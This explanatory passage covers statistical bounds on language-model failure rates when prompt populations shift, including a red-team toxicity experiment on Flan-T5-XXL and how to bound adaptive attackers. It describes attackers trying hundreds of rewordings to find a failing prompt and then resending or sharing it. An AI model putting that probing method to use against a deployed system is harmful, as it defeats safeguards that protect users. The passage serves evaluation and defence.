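A team may have plenty of real user messages but no reference summaries for scoring the answers. If it has scores for prompts from a different population, it can reweight those prompts to resemble the users' messages. The *importance weight* of a prompt $x$ is $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, where $q$ is the distribution of users' messages and $p$ is now the distribution of the scored population.

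Suppose technical messages make up 10% of the scored population and 30% of users' messages, and the two populations are otherwise alike. Technical messages then have a weight of 3 and all others a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses these weights for *rejection sampling*. This method keeps each scored example with probability $w(x)/b$, where $b$ is an upper bound on the weights. With $b=3$, the team keeps every technical message and 26% of the others. The kept messages are independent draws from the users' population, so the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound applies to them.

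The drawback is that the sample shrinks from $n$ scored messages to $n/b$ on average, or from 1,000 to 333 in this example. Because $b$ must be at least as large as the largest weight, one rare kind of prompt can determine how much the sample shrinks. If a kind makes up one in 100,000 scored messages and one in 1,000 user messages, its weight is 100, so $b$ is at least 100 and 10,000 scored messages shrink to about 100 at most.

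Rejection sampling can still give a much lower bound than multiplying by $B$. Suppose the tool fails on four of 100 technical messages and nine of 900 others. The 95% bound for the scored population is 2.1%, and multiplying it by $B = 3$ gives 6.2%. The sample kept by rejection sampling would contain about six failures in 333 messages, which gives a bound of 3.5%. If the tool never fails, both methods give 0.9%.

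Zollo and colleagues extend this approach to quantiles and tail means in *Prompt Risk Control*. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell the scored prompts from the users' prompts. If the two training samples are the same size and the classifier gives a prompt a 75% chance of coming from users, its estimated weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3.
2. Calculate an interval for each weight, such that all the intervals contain the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta_w$, and take the midpoints as estimates.
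3. Thin the scored sample by rejection, using the estimated weights.
4. Bound the loss quantiles of the thinned sample.
5. Widen that bound to allow for errors in the weights.

Step 2 assumes that both populations' probabilities vary smoothly between similar prompts, so the result is no longer distribution-free.

Step 5 can make the bounds much looser. If the widest interval has width $\eta$, with $\eta<1$, the method lowers the bound on the cumulative loss curve by $\eta/(1-\eta)$. (The published formula takes a minimum with zero where it needs a maximum.) For $\eta=0.1$, that is 11 percentage points, so the team would have to use the 61% point of the curve to bound the median, and it could bound the 95% quantile only by the largest possible loss. A useful bound on the 95% quantile requires $\eta$ below 0.048, even before allowing for sampling error.

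### The red-team experiment

Zollo and colleagues tested the correction on one system prompt for Flan-T5-XXL. They had 40,000 scored examples from the Anthropic chat dataset used in their earlier experiment. For the target population, they used 38,961 unscored prompts from the Anthropic Red Team dataset, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. They trained the classifier on about 8,000 data points. The corrected bound on median toxicity holds with 90% confidence, because the weights and the quantile bound each have a 5% chance of error.

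| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from the original chat messages, uncorrected | 0.00078 |
| Corrected bound for red-team prompts | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out red-team prompts | 0.00083 |

The measured value exceeded the uncorrected bound by only about 6%. The corrected bound held but was almost 19 times the measured value. It would still meet a target of 0.025, the example Zollo and colleagues give.

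The median is also of little help in judging the worst cases, because nearly half of the replies could be highly toxic without changing it. A useful bound on the worst 5% would have been much harder to get, because the correction in step 5 subtracts the same number of percentage points at every point on the curve.

Detoxify could score the replies to red-team prompts automatically, and Zollo and colleagues needed those scores to check their bound. A team that can score replies to its target prompts this way is better off counting failures on those prompts than using weights. Weighting is worth considering when a person has to grade every answer, or when the prompts are too objectionable to give to graders.

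### Why weights are hard to estimate for text

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to estimate importance weights from raw prompts, because there are too many possible texts. They instead train the classifier on *embeddings*, lists of several hundred numbers that each represent a prompt's meaning. Even then, a prompt unlike any in the calibration sample can get such a large weight that a valid prediction set has to contain every possible answer. They avoid this by replacing that weight with one based on the calibration sample, by default the largest weight in that sample.

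Embeddings also cause a problem for a team studying phrasings, because they place prompts with similar meanings close together. Two wordings of one request may get nearly the same weight even if users constantly type one and never type the other. If the tool fails on only one wording, the correction can miss the difference.

Knowing $B$ is not a substitute for knowing the individual weights. Suppose 5% of the generator's prompts fail, the failing prompts have no visible feature in common, and no prompt ever appears twice. Users might produce the failing prompts as often as the generator does, or four times as often. A scored sample from the generator and an unscored sample from users would look the same in both cases. A valid upper bound on the users' failure rate must be at least 20% in the second case. Because the samples can't distinguish the cases, the bound must also be at least 20%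 in the first, where the true rate is 5%.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for question-answering systems that can decline to answer. The operator wants the system to answer at least a stated share of users' questions, with at most a stated share of those answers wrong. If the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no method can reliably certify every system that meets both targets, however large the sample.

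Liu and colleagues make certification possible by dividing prompts into groups in advance and assuming that only the frequencies of the groups change. In 1,024 simulated settings, a method given the true weights issued 583 certificates, and one that estimated them issued eight. None of these certificates was false. A simpler method without this guarantee significantly exceeded its limits in 662 settings. Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a real change of population, from SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia articles, to NewsQA, which uses news stories, and it issued no certificate.

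A team can avoid estimating weights by declaring in advance which changes it wants to cover. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) interprets its guarantees as holding under every reweighting in a declared class. For the summarising tool, the team could bound the failure rate at 8% for technical messages and 1% for the rest. If both bounds hold, the overall rate is at most 3.1% when 30% of messages are technical, and at most 8% for any mix. This works only if the distribution of messages within each group stays the same.

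### When the same prompt gives a different result

Importance weighting assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of prompts changes but the distribution of losses for any given prompt doesn't. A change to the tool breaks this assumption, and reweighting the old results can't correct for it.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used one prompt template to calibrate a threshold for when a model should answer, with a limit of 0.10 on the risk of error. The same threshold gave a risk of 0.078 on a template in formal language, but 0.203, about twice the limit, on a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Recalibrating on the step-by-step template reduced its risk to 0.067. Importance weights based on the questions can't correct for this kind of shift, because they are all 1 when the questions stay the same and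 only the template changes.

Model updates can have the same effect, and so can changing the temperature after launch, which Zollo and colleagues assume doesn't happen. If an update turns passes into failures on a share $c$ of prompts, the failure rate can rise from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+c$, and $c$ can't be estimated from the old scores. A certificate therefore no longer applies once the model changes, even if the users stay the same.

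The team can renew the guarantee without new prompts by rerunning the original 299 rewordings on the new version and counting failures again, provided that nobody used those rewordings to develop the update. The same rerun can detect an unannounced change. If an update makes the tool fail on 1% of rewordings, a test of 299 has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 18% for a test of 20.

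Graders can also invalidate a corrected bound. Human graders may apply different standards to unfamiliar prompts and so assign a different loss to the same answer. Even a fixed automatic grader can invalidate the bound if its errors are concentrated in one kind of prompt. Suppose the tool fails only on technical messages, 20% of the time, and the grader misses half of these failures. When technical messages make up 10% of the sample, the true failure rate is 2% and the graded rate is 1%. When they make up 30%, the true rate is 6%, but reweighting the graded sample with perfect importance weights would give only 3%. An allowance of one percentage point for grading errors, measured on the original sample, would be two points too small.

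### Users who react to the answers

Some users choose their next prompt after seeing the model's last answer. Their prompts don't come from a fixed population, so a bound computed from sampled prompts doesn't cover them.

Suppose the tool fails on 1% of the generator's rewordings. Someone who tries 300 independent rewordings from the same generator has a 95% chance of finding a failure. They can then resend the failing prompt or share it, and the failure rate among those messages can reach 100%. The ratio bound is consistent with this because a population that contains only the failing 1% has a $B$ of at least 100, so $B\varepsilon$ is at least 1.

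If users react to a model in a stable pattern, a team may be able to include those reactions in the population. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies people who alter their inputs in response to a model, and uses total variation distance to extend guarantees to sequences of alterations that converge. An attacker who changes tactics after every new defence doesn't produce such a sequence.

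Online methods don't need a stable pattern. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, analyse a system that predicts an upper limit on each loss and adjusts its level after seeing the actual loss. For any sequence of losses, the share that exceeds the limit over $T$ rounds differs from the target $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\gamma}{T\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of each adjustment. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=0.05$ and 1,000 rounds, that is 1.9 percentage points. The guarantee covers adaptive users, but like online control of the tail mean, it applies to the whole sequence rather than to any one prompt.

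The guarantee also limits how often the loss exceeds the predicted limit, not how often the tool fails. If an attacker makes every summary worthless, the predicted limit rises to the maximum possible loss, so the prediction is correct even though the tool fails every time. A high limit is still useful as a signal to refuse a request or send it to a person.

Opoku and Banahene also tried giving more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one. This follows *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), which bounds the loss in coverage by a weighted sum of total variation distances. Weighting gave no consistent advantage over simpler online rules on streams built from MMLU, TruthfulQA and RealToxicityPrompts. Opoku and Banahene's bound for a single prompt depends on an unknown constant, so they don't present it as a certificate.

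A bound on a fixed set of red-team attacks is still informative about similar attacks, even though Zollo and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to be able to sample a true adversarial population. If 40% of the attacks succeed, anyone who copies them can expect similar results, so a high success rate is strong evidence of a weakness. A low rate is reassuring about people who reuse known attacks, but not about someone who revises an attack each time it fails. The attacks may also suit a different model from the one being tested, since people wrote the Anthropic red-team prompts while attacking Anthropic's own models, not Flan-T5-XXL.

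To cover attackers who adapt, the team can treat each attacker as one draw. It picks people at random from a defined pool, gives each the same time and number of attempts, and lets them react to the answers however they like. If none of 59 attackers succeeds, the team can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the pool would succeed under the same conditions. The bound doesn't cover attackers who have more time or who learn from one another after launch.
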